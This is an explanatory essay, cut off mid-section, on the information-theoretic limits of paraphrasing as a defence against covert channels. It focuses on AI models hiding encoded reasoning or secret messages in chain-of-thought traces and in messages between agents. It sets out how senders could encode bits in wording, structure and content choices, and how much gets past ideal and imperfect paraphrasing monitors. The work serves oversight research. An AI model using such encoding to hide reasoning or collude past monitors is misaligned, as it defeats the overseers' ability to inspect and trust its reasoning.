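# How much hidden information can survive paraphrasing: limits of rewriting text to close covert channels

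## Covert channels, and why anyone would paraphrase a model's reasoning

A covert channel is a way of passing information through a medium that wasn't set up to carry it. For example, two people who have agreed on a code can hide a message in an ordinary letter by choosing between "begin" and "start" in different places, and other readers won't notice it. Hiding messages in innocent-looking material is called steganography. One countermeasure is to rewrite the text before it reaches the receiver, keeping its meaning, which requires no knowledge of the code.

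This countermeasure has a new use with large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. Many of these models write out intermediate steps before they answer, in text called a reasoning trace, chain of thought or scratchpad. People can inspect the trace, but inspection is less useful if the trace also carries a message they cannot see. A developer can therefore have another model paraphrase the trace before anyone or anything uses it. How well this works depends on how many of the bits a sender could put into a text remain recoverable from the paraphrase.

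### The confinement problem and the prisoners' problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a version of this question in computer security. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer can stop the program from reading other files, but it is harder to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. This is the confinement problem. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence.

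Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with crude ones, such as a program writing the data into a file that its owner can open. Further down the list, the program encodes data in the amounts on a bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. In the last case, the program varies the load it puts on the machine, and another program running at the same time observes the slowdown. Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for channels like the last, which are "not intended for information transfer at all", and classed the bill as a legitimate channel open to misuse. By that standard, a text carrying a hidden message is a misused legitimate channel. The term has since come to be used more loosely. *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026), a test of defences against hidden messages in model outputs, applies it to text, and this wider sense is more convenient for discussing paraphrasing.

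Lampson's analysis of the bill applies to text with little change. Restricting the bill's form cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but to eliminate it, the customer must determine everything that enters the channel, for instance by computing the bill from a published price list. For a reasoning trace, an overseer would have to write the trace, which defeats the purpose of having a model do the reasoning. Lampson also named a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to bound the channel's capacity. Paraphrasing is an attempt to do this for text.

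The other founding story is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Alice and Bob are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters if he can read them, and he will put both in solitary confinement if he finds anything encrypted, so they have to hide their plan in letters that look harmless. By convention, the warden knows the general method but not the secret key. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) recounts the story's origin. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report the number of missiles without revealing their location. Each side had to consider what else the other's sensors might secretly transmit, and Simmons used the prisoners to interest academics in a problem that was then classified.

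A warden can do one of two things with a letter. Anderson, in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, calls a warden passive if he only monitors the traffic and raises an alarm when he finds something, and active if he tries to strip hidden messages out of whatever passes through his hands. Wartime censors were active wardens, and one anecdote about them has become a fixture of the field. Futility Closet's *Followup* (2016) quotes it from a trade magazine of June 1917. A cable from Sweden to New York read "Father is dead". The British censor, on a hunch, changed "dead" to "deceased". Soon a question came back the other way: "Is father dead or deceased?" (Anderson sets the story in the Second World War, which the date of the magazine rules out.)

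A paraphraser is an active warden, which has the advantage that it can act without proof, as the censor did when he suspected that "dead" was a code word. A passive warden does need some such proof, and it is hard to get for reasoning traces. Classical detection compares a suspect text with a sample of innocent ones. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is circular for model reasoning, because an auditor must already know which traces are innocent in order to collect the sample. Normal reasoning also differs considerably between models, so a sample from one may be no guide to another. Dimgba and Williams found that even a rewriting method that destroyed nearly all the hidden messages of one type gave little protection when it ran only on texts that a cautious detector had flagged.

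According to Anderson, an active warden can close the channel completely if his model of the communication is at least as good as the prisoners' and the hidden information can be separated cleanly from the open information, so that he can replace the hidden part with noise. If the two can't be separated, he can only reduce the channel's bandwidth. For example, he can change "dead" to "deceased" without changing the news about father, but if the prisoners signal by choosing whether to send that news at all, he can't remove the signal without changing what news gets sent.

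### What a trace might hide, and from whom

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, study what they and others call encoded reasoning, in which features of a trace carry reasoning steps that a human reader would not see in them. They argue that training could produce it because training rewards correct answers but may also penalise some of the steps that lead to them, for making the text too long or for not being what the user expects to see. A model that disguises those steps avoids the penalty and still gets the reward. Human writing contains almost no examples of encoded reasoning, but a model that learns by trial and error on its own output can pick it up if it stumbles on it often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

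Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to hide reasoning steps in its choice of words, to show that this is possible. The model had to give political answers that matched a user's leaning, which followed from a small calculation about birth years and presidential elections. Models trained to answer at once could not do the calculation. Models trained to start with one of 18 stock opening sentences, each standing for an intermediate result, matched the user's views more often, though the text never showed the calculation. Randomly chosen openings gave no such benefit, so the gain came from the information in the choice. Even with 2,000 worked examples, two of the six training runs failed to learn to use the code accurately. The experiment shows that a model can use a code it has been taught, but it is no evidence that a model will invent one. Roger and Greenblatt thought it unlikely that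 the models of 2023 were doing so on ordinary maths and logic problems.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two settings in which hidden information would matter. In the first, a model writes a trace and then reads it while producing its answer, so the sender and receiver are the same model at different times. This is still communication in the technical sense. MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, gives the example of a disk drive, which sends data from a computer to the same computer at a later time. In the second setting, one model writes and a different one reads, as when AI agents pass work along a chain.

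When one model passes text to another, the defender can paraphrase it at the handover. A model that reads its own text has no handover, so the defender has to interrupt it, rewrite what it has written so far and make it continue from the rewritten version. Paraphrasing after the model has answered doesn't help, because the model has already used the original. Roger and Greenblatt propose interrupting a long trace several times, so that only a little hidden information could pass from each stretch to the next. They also want the paraphraser to be a weaker model than the writer, too weak to read the hidden message and copy it into the paraphrase.

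Paraphrasing cannot affect reasoning that a model never writes down. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy posted on the forum LessWrong, separates encoded reasoning in the text from computation that happens only in the model's internal activations.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Measuring what survives takes three quantities from information theory. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which of several possibilities occurred. If possibility x has probability p(x), the entropy is

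H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. A choice among 18 opening sentences has at most log₂ 18, or about 4.2, bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits that seeing one variable reveals, on average, about another. Write M for the hidden message and R for what the receiver sees:

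I(M; R) = H(M) − H(M | R),

where the last term is the uncertainty about M that remains once R is known. Suppose Alice tosses a fair coin and sends the result through a channel that flips the bit 10% of the time. MacKay uses this channel, the binary symmetric channel, as a first example. Before Bob looks, he lacks 1 bit. Afterwards he still lacks 0.47 bit, since what he sees may be wrong. The difference, 0.53 bit, is the mutual information.

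Capacity is the largest mutual information a sender can achieve through a channel. Mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each symbol. If Alice sends a 1 nine times in ten, her mutual information with Bob falls to about 0.21 bit per use, and if she always sends a 1, it is zero. It is highest when she sends 0s and 1s equally often, so the capacity of this channel is about 0.53 bit per use.

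Noise on this scale slows a sender down but doesn't stop her. In MacKay's simplest scheme, Alice sends every bit three times and Bob takes a majority vote, which cuts the error rate from 10% to about 3% at a third of the speed. Better codes can make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate below capacity. Lampson had already seen that a confined program can leak data reliably, though slowly, if it has any effect on the machine's load, however small.

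Suppose a sender encodes one bit by choosing between "dead" and "deceased". A censor who always writes "deceased" reduces the capacity to zero, and so does one who picks between the words by tossing a coin. A censor who swaps the words at random one time in ten leaves 0.53 bit. A censor who swaps them every time leaves the whole bit, because a receiver who knows this can swap them back. The share of words that a paraphraser changes is therefore a poor measure of protection, which depends on whether a receiver can still infer the original choice from the result.

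Hidden information in text is usually measured in bits per kilobyte (KB), where a kilobyte is about a thousand characters, or some 170 English words. Roger and Greenblatt treat the encoder, paraphraser and decoder together as one channel and report that, under the right conditions, their best schemes got no more than 3 bits per KB through it. Experiments like this can only approach a channel's capacity from below, because capacity is the maximum over every possible scheme and an experiment tests only some of them. Mutual information, on the other hand, can overstate how much a receiver learns, because it counts bits that are present in the text whether or not the receiver can extract them. Anwar and colleagues give encryption as the standard example, since it may leave all the information in place and still make it useless to a reader with limited computing power.

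### Wording, structure and content

A sender has three places in a text to hide information, and a paraphraser has different rights over each.

| Place | What the sender varies | May a paraphraser change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Synonyms, phrasing, grammar | Yes, freely |
| Structure | Order of points, number and length of steps, layout, type of opening | In part |
| Content | Which facts, examples, names and numbers appear | No |

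Two paraphrases of the same text share its meaning but may differ in wording. Their structure can differ only where the meaning doesn't depend on it, so a paraphraser can reorder a list of unrelated reasons but has to keep the steps of a proof in sequence. How much the structure changes in practice depends largely on the instructions. A model told simply to paraphrase may work sentence by sentence and keep the order and number of points, even where it could change them without changing the meaning.

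Paraphrasing fails when a message is hidden in the choice of content. A sender with several true and relevant points to make can encode the message in which ones it mentions, and a faithful paraphrase will repeat the selection. Roger and Greenblatt note that open-ended questions offer many opportunities to hide information, while a worked answer to a maths problem depends on a few necessary insights. They also describe a text built around an invented acronym. A paraphraser may be unable to tell the acronym from a real one, so it keeps it, because dropping a real one would damage the text.

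One response is to let the paraphraser remove content as well as reword it. Besides a plain paraphraser, Roger and Greenblatt tested one that sees the original question and keeps only what is relevant to answering it. This model can remove a useless detail that a strict paraphraser must keep, but it may also cut something the answer needs. A sender can still encode information by choosing among relevant details.

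### Watermarks, and a reversal of roles

Much of the evidence on what survives paraphrasing comes from research on watermarking, which aims to make hidden signals survive. A watermark is a statistical signal that a language model's operator puts into generated text so that a detector with the key can recognise it later. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as an identifier for the user who requested the text. Someone who paraphrases a watermarked text is usually trying to pass it off as human writing. Watermarking researchers therefore treat the paraphraser as an attacker and a surviving signal as a success, whereas a defender who paraphrases text to close a covert channel wants the signal destroyed.

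Anderson and Petitcolas drew a related contrast before language models existed. In the prisoners' problem, the warden wins by detecting that a letter carries hidden information. Everyone may already know that a copyright mark is present, so an attacker gains nothing by detecting it and wins by making it unusable. A paraphraser guarding against covert channels shares the warden's goal of stopping hidden communication, but pursues it as the copyright attacker would, by making the hidden information unusable.

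Watermarking results therefore transfer with the labels reversed, but not directly, because detecting a watermark and recovering a covert message are different objectives, as Dimgba and Williams caution. Watermark studies mostly report a detection rate, the share of marked texts that a detector flags at a stated rate of false alarms on unmarked ones. The detector's yes or no conveys at most one bit per text, and it can combine faint evidence from hundreds of words to decide. A receiver who wants a 30-bit message has to divide the same evidence among 30 bits. If a detector still finds a watermark in nearly every paraphrase, that shows the paraphraser left a trace of the original wording, but not how many bits a sender could have put through the same paraphraser. Studies of multi-bit watermarks come closer to measuring that.

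## Theory: a perfect paraphraser still passes on the meaning

A perfect paraphraser would replace all of the sender's wording without changing the meaning. Real paraphrasers don't reliably do either, but the perfect one is simple enough to prove things about. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) consider a monitor that intercepts messages between AI agents and paraphrases them before passing them on. Their theorem is that under ideal paraphrasing, the capacity of a covert channel is at most the entropy of meaning, which is the entropy left when all texts with the same meaning count as one. The idea is sound, but the limit as printed is too low for some senders, sometimes by a large factor.

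The paper models writing in two steps. Given a prompt x, the language model draws a meaning from a distribution h(x), then draws a wording for that meaning. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and draws a new wording. The paper gives the limit on the hidden information that can survive as H(h(x)), the entropy of the meanings the model would normally produce for that prompt.

### The proof, step by step

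Let M be the hidden message, F the meaning of the text that the sender writes, and R the paraphrase that the receiver sees. The sender picks a meaning to suit the message, and the paraphraser puts that meaning into new words, so the three form a chain:

M → F → R.

The sender also picks a wording, but an ideal paraphraser ignores it. Once F is fixed, R therefore adds nothing about M, which in symbols is I(M; R | F) = 0. One can add up the information that F and R jointly give about M in either order:

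I(M; F, R) = I(M; F) + I(M; R | F) = I(M; R) + I(M; F | R).

Since I(M; R | F) is zero and I(M; F | R) can't be negative, it follows that

I(M; R) ≤ I(M; F).

This is the data-processing inequality. Nothing that anyone does to F afterwards can increase the information it carries about M. And because I(M; F) = H(F) − H(F | M), that information can't exceed the entropy of F itself, so

I(M; R) ≤ H(F).

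The proof holds for any code, however clever the sender and receiver are. Sharing a secret key K doesn't raise the limit either, because the same steps give I(M; R | K) ≤ H(F | K) ≤ H(F), provided the paraphraser's choice of words doesn't depend on K.

Motwani and colleagues give a shorter proof, but it has a gap. They define the ideal paraphraser only as a random map from one wording to another, then say its effect is to "decouple the lexical distribution from the channel input distribution". The whole argument depends on that decoupling, but a random map does not guarantee it, so the definition should require it. For example, a paraphraser that replaces one word in ten at random is a random map, even though it keeps most of the original wording.

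The theorem is titled "Semantic content entropy exists despite paraphrasing", but it gives only an upper limit on capacity, so it doesn't rule out a capacity of zero. Some capacity does remain if the sender can choose among N clearly different meanings and the paraphraser preserves the choice, because the receiver can then recover it from the paraphrase.

### Four meanings with four wordings each

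Suppose a hotel clerk sends each guest a one-sentence tip recommending the museum, the beach, the market or the castle, and knows four ways to phrase each recommendation. The clerk can choose among 16 sentences, so the choice can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits, with two in the place and two in the phrasing.

Now a colleague paraphrases every tip before it goes out. An accomplice among the guests can still see which of the four places the clerk recommended, but the wording is the colleague's, so each tip passes on only log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

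If the clerk learns 1,000 phrasings for each place, there are 4,000 possible sentences, which can carry almost 12 bits before paraphrasing but still only 2 bits afterwards. Adding a fifth place to recommend raises the limit to 2.3 bits, even if the clerk has only one phrasing for it. Someone with an ideal paraphraser would therefore need to consider only how many different things the sender could acceptably say, regardless of how many ways the sender could phrase them.

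### Whose distribution of meanings?

Motwani and colleagues use the standard definition of capacity, a maximum over everything the sender might do. But they bound it by the entropy of one distribution, the model's usual one, so the bound doesn't match the definition.

Suppose the clerk normally recommends the beach to 97 guests in 100 and each of the other three places to one. The entropy of these recommendations is 0.24 bits per tip, which would be the printed limit. But a clerk who is sending a hidden message can recommend all four places equally often and send 2 bits per tip, more than eight times as much. If the clerk normally recommended the beach every time, the printed limit would be zero, but the clerk could still send 2 bits per tip.

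A sender who is free to pick any of N acceptable meanings can convey at most log₂ N bits. This follows from the proof above, because H(F) reaches its maximum of log₂ N when all N meanings are equally likely.

The printed limit does hold for a sender who must imitate the model's usual behaviour. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) gives a similar limit for hiding messages in generated text without paraphrasing. A perfectly undetectable sender must produce each text exactly as often as the model normally would, so it can hide, on average, no more bits than the entropy of the model's distribution over texts. Motwani and colleagues consider such senders in much of their paper, which may explain the error.

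However, a sender has to imitate normal behavior only if someone is checking. No single tip about the castle is suspicious, so detecting the clerk's change of habit requires comparing many tips with a record of what the clerk used to recommend. Such a record is hard to get for reasoning traces because of the circularity that Anwar and colleagues pointed out. A defender without one should assume a capacity of log₂ N bits. A sender can also fall between the two cases by using the rare meanings somewhat too often, which passes more bits than exact imitation but leaves more evidence.

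Motwani and colleagues also propose that, in practice, senders could never reach the limit on average. One reason they give is that text can be ambiguous. "She has wings" may describe a bird or be a metaphor, so a reader can't always recover the meaning. But a sender can avoid ambiguous sentences. In the clerk example, a reader won't confuse a castle with a beach, so the clerk reaches exactly 2 bits. Their other reason is that existing steganography algorithms are imperfect, which could change.

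### Forced and free content

N counts only the meanings that the sender could have chosen. Suppose a guest asks which of the four places is open on Mondays, and only the museum is. A clerk who has to answer correctly has only one possible meaning to send, so the choice of meaning can carry log₂ 1 = 0 hidden bits. The guest may still learn up to 2 bits from the answer, but only about which place is open.

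The entropy of everything a text says is therefore the wrong figure for a covert channel. Write X for whatever the task dictates, and suppose the receiver knows it. The limit then becomes

I(M; R | X) ≤ H(F | X),

the entropy of meaning that is left once the forced content is fixed. A report that has to make ten points, in a fixed order, leaves nothing. If any three of the ten will do, there are 120 possible selections, worth up to 6.9 bits, and if the paraphraser also keeps the three in their original order, the six possible orders add 2.6 bits.

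*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (Huo and Xiang, 2026) gives a fuller model, in which a sender starts from an innocent meaning and may alter it up to a limit. A rewriter may then alter the result up to limits on both wording and meaning. If the rewriter may not change any meanings, it can only swap one synonym for another, which makes it an ideal paraphraser. The formula for the capacity then reduces to the entropy of the sent meaning given the innocent one, which is zero if the sender cannot change the innocent meaning.

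Their formula for a source with two equally likely values gives a rough idea of how much partly free content can hide. A sender who may change one statement in ten can hide 0.47 bits per statement if the rewriter preserves every meaning. If the rewriter may also change one statement in ten, the rate falls to 0.21 bits. Both figures assume that the receiver knows the innocent version, but when the rewriter preserves every meaning, the general formula gives the same rate for a receiver who doesn't know it. The receiver then doesn't have to know which parts of a long text the task required and which parts the sender chose.

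If a paraphraser could identify the content the sender was free to choose, it could scramble that content and leave the rest alone. Motwani and colleagues explain why this is difficult. An agent may carry out its tasks in an order that depends on events the monitor can't observe. If the agent reports the steps in an unusual order, the monitor can't determine whether the events required that order or the agent is using it as a code. Changing the order might remove a hidden message, but it might also give the other agents a false account of what happened.

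### What a useful paraphrase has to keep

A defender might try to get below the entropy of meaning by letting the paraphraser blur the content a little. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, describes what this can achieve. It needs a distortion measure d(x, x̂), which assigns a cost to receiving x̂ when the original was x. The rate-distortion function is

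R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all ways of producing X̂ from X whose average distortion is at most D.

Shannon's theorem is that a compressor can meet the tolerance D at any rate above R(D) and at no rate below it. R(D) falls as the tolerance grows, and it reaches zero once the same output for every original would be good enough. Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification*, have put the theorem and its proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

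R(D) is the least information about a text's content that a paraphrase of the required quality can pass on. If a text consists of yes-or-no statements, each equally likely to be a yes or a no, a paraphraser that may get one in ten wrong has to pass on at least 0.53 bits per statement. The censor who swapped "dead" and "deceased" at random one time in ten let through the same amount, so no other way of making that many errors would have let through less. The minimum falls to 0.19 bits with one error in four, and to zero with one error in two, because the reader could then do as well by guessing.

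How much a paraphrase has to keep also depends on what people want it for. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, worked out the case in which the compressed version must serve a whole family of tasks. They call two inputs equivalent if no task in the family depends on the difference between them. If the tasks are all those that don't depend on wording, the equivalence classes are the meanings, and the theorem reads

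least rate = H(text) − H(text | meaning) − δ = H(meaning) − δ,

where δ is the loss of predictive performance, in bits, that one is willing to accept on any of the tasks. For the hotel tips, with all 16 sentences equally likely and no loss allowed, this gives 4 − 2 = 2 bits. An all-purpose paraphrase thus has to pass on the entropy of meaning, which is also the most that an ideal paraphraser lets through. Blurring saves bits only one for one with the damage it does to the hardest task.

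Rewriting can remove much more information when the text has to serve only a narrow purpose. Dubois and colleagues give the example of coin tosses where only the number of heads matters. Recording 1,000 tosses takes 1,000 bits, while recording the number of heads takes about 6. They also trained an image compressor on this principle. On one large collection of photographs, its files were more than 1,000 times smaller than JPEGs, and programs could still classify the pictures as well as before. Roger and Greenblatt's question-aware paraphraser applies the same principle to text.

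Information about the content has to survive paraphrasing, and in *Coding into a source*, Agarwal, Sahai and Mitter proved that a sender can use it to carry a message. Their rewriter may change a text in any way, provided it keeps long texts within distortion D with near certainty. Two parties who share a supply of random numbers can then communicate through it reliably at any rate below R(D), using texts that have the statistics of ordinary ones. They need to know only how much distortion the rewriter is allowed, not how it works.

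The theorem's converse is better news for defenders, because it shows that some rewriters within the same tolerance limit every sender to R(D). Agarwal and colleagues describe one that passes on as little information as the tolerance allows when a text looks statistically normal, and returns junk when it doesn't. Such a paraphraser would force the hotel clerk to keep to the usual 97 beaches in 100, and would bring the limit back down to the entropy of the clerk's habit. But it would need to know that habit, as an auditor would.

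The condition "with near certainty" is needed because a limit on average error doesn't guarantee a reliable channel. Agarwal and colleagues describe a rewriter that tosses a coin once, before the first text arrives. If the coin lands heads, the rewriter passes on every text unchanged, and if it lands tails, it outputs only zeros. The average error for a string of random bits is 25%, yet no one can communicate reliably through this rewriter. It is also a weak defence, because the sender's entire message gets through half the time.

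They also prove a version for texts written to a "cover story" that everyone knows, including the rewriter. The rate depends only on what the cover story leaves open, so it is zero if the cover story determines all the content. This is the same division into forced and free content, but here the rewriter is allowed some distortion.

### Meaning as a set of interchangeable texts

The hotel example treats a meaning as a set of sentences that can stand in for one another. Niu and Zhang (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication*, build a general information theory on this idea, with the aim of transmitting meanings more cheaply than exact symbols. Their starting point is pairs of sentences that differ only in having "happy" where the other has "joyful". What they call a synonymous mapping assigns to each meaning a set of texts, and no text belongs to two sets. The probability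 of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of its texts, and the entropy of meaning is

H_s = −Σ p(Uᵢ) log₂ p(Uᵢ),

where Uᵢ is the set of texts with meaning i. It can't exceed the ordinary entropy. In a shorter paper of the same title, Niu and Zhang take four symbols with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which have an entropy of 1.97 bits. Grouping the first two and the last two as synonyms leaves 0.97 bits.

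They define a semantic capacity and prove that it is at least as large as Shannon's capacity. This doesn't contradict the argument above, because semantic capacity doesn't count the bits of a hidden message that a receiver can recover. In place of mutual information, they use H(X) + H(Y) − H_s(X, Y), which combines the entropies of the exact symbols with the joint entropy of the meanings. In their worked example this comes to 1.51 bits, although the meaning of one of the two variables has an entropy of only 0.97 bits, and no observation can reveal more about a variable than its entropy. The ordinary mutual information in that example is 0.63 bits between the exact symbols and 0.23 bits between their meanings, so grouping synonyms reduces it, consistent with the data-processing inequality.

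Other theories of meaning stay within Shannon's limit. *Semantic Channel Theory* (Xu, 2026) defines meaning by what follows logically from a set of statements, and proves that the capacity for meaning is at most the capacity of the channel that carries it. *Semantic Rate-Distortion Theory* (2026) uses ordinary mutual information throughout, and brings in meaning only through restrictions on the encoder and decoder and through the standard for an acceptable copy. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025) uses another measure, which for a given channel is also at most Shannon's.

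Huo and Xiang start from Niu and Zhang's framework and find that the claim of a larger capacity doesn't carry over to hiding information. Having to preserve meaning leaves the sender fewer ways to alter the text, but it also limits the damage the rewriter can do, and either effect can be larger. In an approximate example with three symbols, treating two as synonyms lowered the sender's rate from 0.298 bits to between 0.187 and 0.266, depending on how common each was.

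### If sameness of meaning is vague

All of these theories that count synonyms as one need texts to fall into sets that don't overlap. This requires "means the same as" to be an equivalence relation, and *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) lists the conditions. One is transitivity, which means that if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Ordinary language doesn't meet this condition. Niu and Zhang group "happy", "joyful", "content" and "joyous" as words with the same or a similar meaning. But "content" is also close to "satisfied", and "satisfied" to "not complaining", and few people would call someone joyous just for not complaining. Niu and Zhang assume that human knowledge or the application supplies the sets, and they leave ambiguity to later work.

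Whether two answers mean the same thing also depends on the question. "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" are equivalent for someone who wants to know the capital, but not for someone who asked for a full sentence. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested how well standard software judges such cases, using 1,000 pairs of answers for each test. A general-purpose measure of sentence similarity gave an average score of 0.91 out of 1 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. Models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another gave 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length.

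This makes the entropy of meaning hard to measure. The usual method is to sample several answers from a model, group those that imply each other, and compute the entropy of the groups. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested several ways of grouping answers and found that they agreed with a human on roughly 80 to 90% of pairs. Even with good grouping, a small sample misses rare meanings, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that common estimates come out too low. A defender who relied on one would underestimate the channel's capacity. But software that puts equivalent answers in separate groups raises the estimate, so it isn't clear whether a given figure is too high or too low.

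Finally, people differ in what they take a text to mean. Xu shows that when two agents have different vocabularies, some meaning can be lost between them even if every symbol arrives intact. Accomplices, by contrast, may share distinctions that nobody else makes. The censor in the wartime story treated "dead" and "deceased" as synonyms, but the man who received the cable evidently saw a difference.

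Most of the theorem still holds, because the proof requires only that the paraphrase depend on the text solely through some property F, which need not be meaning. For any paraphraser, we can call two texts equivalent if it would produce every possible paraphrase with the same probability from either. This relation is transitive by construction and requires no judgement about language. The proof then works with a text's equivalence class as F, so the information a free sender can get past the paraphraser is at most the logarithm of the number of classes.

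On this version, the paraphraser determines which differences in meaning count. If it treats "dead" and "deceased" alike, the difference disappears, whatever it meant to the accomplices. The sender can use any distinction the paraphraser preserves, even one that no human would call a difference in meaning. Suppose two of the clerk's phrasings are instructions ("go and see the museum") and two are opinions ("the museum is worth a visit"), and the colleague preserves that distinction. Each of the four meanings then splits into two, making eight, so 3 bits get through instead of 2.

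A useful paraphrase also still has to keep some minimum amount of information. Dubois and colleagues define equivalence by a list of tasks, which replaces the vague question of what a text means with one a defender has to answer anyway, namely what people will use the paraphrase for. But a text has no single entropy of meaning that can be calculated without specifying a paraphraser or a purpose.

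The exact version is also too strict to be of much use for real language models. Almost any change to a model's input slightly shifts its output probabilities, so nearly every text forms its own class, and the limit rises to the logarithm of the number of possible texts. A useful limit has to account for the size of those shifts.

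## Theory: how much gets past an imperfect paraphraser

Real paraphrasers keep some of the original wording, and even where they change it, their choice of words depends a little on the words they read. In information theory, such a paraphraser is a noisy channel. For each text x the sender might write, the paraphraser produces each possible paraphrase y with some probability p(y | x), and these probabilities determine the channel's capacity. If two texts lead to almost the same probabilities, the choice between them carries almost no information.

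### A colleague who leaves half the sentences alone

Suppose the hotel clerk can again recommend four places, with four phrasings for each, but the colleague who paraphrases the tips leaves the sentence as it is half the time. The other half, he picks one of the four phrasings for that place at random, possibly the one the clerk used. He never changes the place.

The clerk's phrasing therefore comes out with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8, and each of the other three with probability 1/8. For someone who knows which phrasing the clerk chose, the uncertainty about what comes out is

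H(out | in) = −(5/8) log₂(5/8) − 3 × (1/8) log₂(1/8) = 0.42 + 1.13 = 1.55 bits.

If the clerk uses the four phrasings equally often, they also come out equally often, which gives H(out) = 2 bits. The mutual information is the difference:

I(in; out) = 2 − 1.55 = 0.45 bits.

The colleague treats all phrasings alike, so the clerk can't send more information by using some more often than others, and the capacity of the wording is 0.45 bits. The place still carries 2 bits, as it would with an ideal paraphraser, so each tip can carry 2.45 bits in total, compared with 4 bits without a paraphraser.

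An accomplice who could tell which half of the sentences went through untouched would get 1 of the wording's 2 bits per tip. Because he can't, he gets less than half a bit. The leak also shrinks faster than the share of untouched sentences. If the colleague leaves only one sentence in ten alone, the wording adds 0.02 bits. When the share is small, halving it cuts the leak to about a quarter.

But a colleague who never keeps the original phrasing still leaks information. If he always picks one of the other three at random, the accomplice learns from each tip one phrasing that the clerk did not use, which is worth log₂ 4 − log₂ 3 = 0.42 bits. That is almost as much as the lazy colleague lets through. A paraphraser told to avoid the original's words could have the same problem. The leak falls to zero only if the colleague chooses his phrasing without regard to the clerk's.

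The number of phrasings matters with the lazy colleague, though it wouldn't with an ideal paraphraser. If the clerk knows 1,000 phrasings for each place, the wording adds 4.0 bits per tip instead of 0.45.

### Why noise slows a sender but doesn't stop it

Under Shannon's coding theorem, good codes can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below capacity, but no code can do so at a higher rate.

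To see why, suppose the clerk writes 100 tips in reply to questions that dictate the place, so that only the phrasing is free. There are 4¹⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences of phrasings. The lazy colleague turns any one of them into one of about 2¹⁵⁵ likely sequences, since each tip adds 1.55 bits of uncertainty. If the clerk used all 2²⁰⁰ sequences, the accomplice could never tell which one a given result came from. But the two can agree to use only a small selection, far enough apart that their likely paraphrases hardly overlap. There is room for about

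2²⁰⁰ / 2¹⁵⁵ = 2⁴⁵

of them, so the clerk can send about 45 bits, or 0.45 per tip. Shannon proved that a selection made at random will almost always do, provided the sequences are long and the rate stays below capacity.

Moulin and Wang (2004), in *Capacity and Random-Coding Exponents for Channel Coding with Side Information*, worked out how quickly decoding errors become rare as the text gets longer when a hostile party rewrites it. They assume that the rewriter stays within a fixed limit on how much of each text it alters, and that the sender and receiver share a secret key. If the sender writes the text from scratch, the probability of error over N symbols falls at least about as fast as 2^(−N(C−R)), where C is the capacity and R is the sender's rate. A sender who stays 0.1 bits per symbol below capacity can therefore halve the error rate with every ten extra symbols, once the text is long.

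The capacity of a channel like the one through the lazy colleague is zero only if the paraphraser produces every paraphrase with the same probability whatever the sender wrote. If two texts lead to even slightly different probabilities, the receiver can tell them apart from enough examples. More thorough rewording therefore makes the sender use more text per bit. With the colleague who leaves one sentence in ten alone, the clerk needs about 49 tips per bit, or about 49,000 tips for a 1,000-bit message. In practice, such a sender is likely to run out of text, and short messages need even more text per bit.

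The theorem also guarantees only that good codes exist. A language model would have to find or learn one and use it while doing its task, so a real model may transmit far less than the channel's capacity.

An exception arises when the sender and the rewriter have to respect their limits only on average. *The Gaussian Watermarking Game* by Cohen and Lapidoth, parts of which they presented in 2000, proved that no positive rate is achievable in this case. Moulin and Wang explain that the rewriter can use its whole allowance to obliterate some texts completely, so the chance of failure never goes to zero. This is a weak defence, like that of the rewriter that tosses a single coin and then passes on everything or nothing.

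### Information hiding as a game

The lazy colleague's habits were fixed, but in general a defender can choose a paraphraser to suit the threat, and a sender can choose a code to suit the paraphraser. O'Sullivan, Moulin and Ettinger (1998), in *Information theoretic analysis of steganography*, treated this as a game in which the sender tries to raise the mutual information and an attacker, in this case the paraphraser, tries to lower it. Both have to keep their changes small, because the sender's text must still resemble the innocent cover text it started from and the paraphraser's output must still be useful.

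O'Sullivan and Moulin (2003), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding*, define the hiding capacity as the value of this game, which is the rate when both sides play as well as they can. O'Sullivan explained in WashU's *Theory can help disable terrorists' messages* that the hider can use this capacity to know that no more will fit, and the attacker can use it to know that "you can't block any more than this".

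When neither the paraphraser nor the receiver knows the cover text, the formula is

C(D₁, D₂) = max min [ I(U; Y) − I(U; S) ],

with the maximum over p(x, u | s) and the minimum over p(y | x). The symbols mean the following.

- S is a symbol of the cover text, such as one word or one statement.
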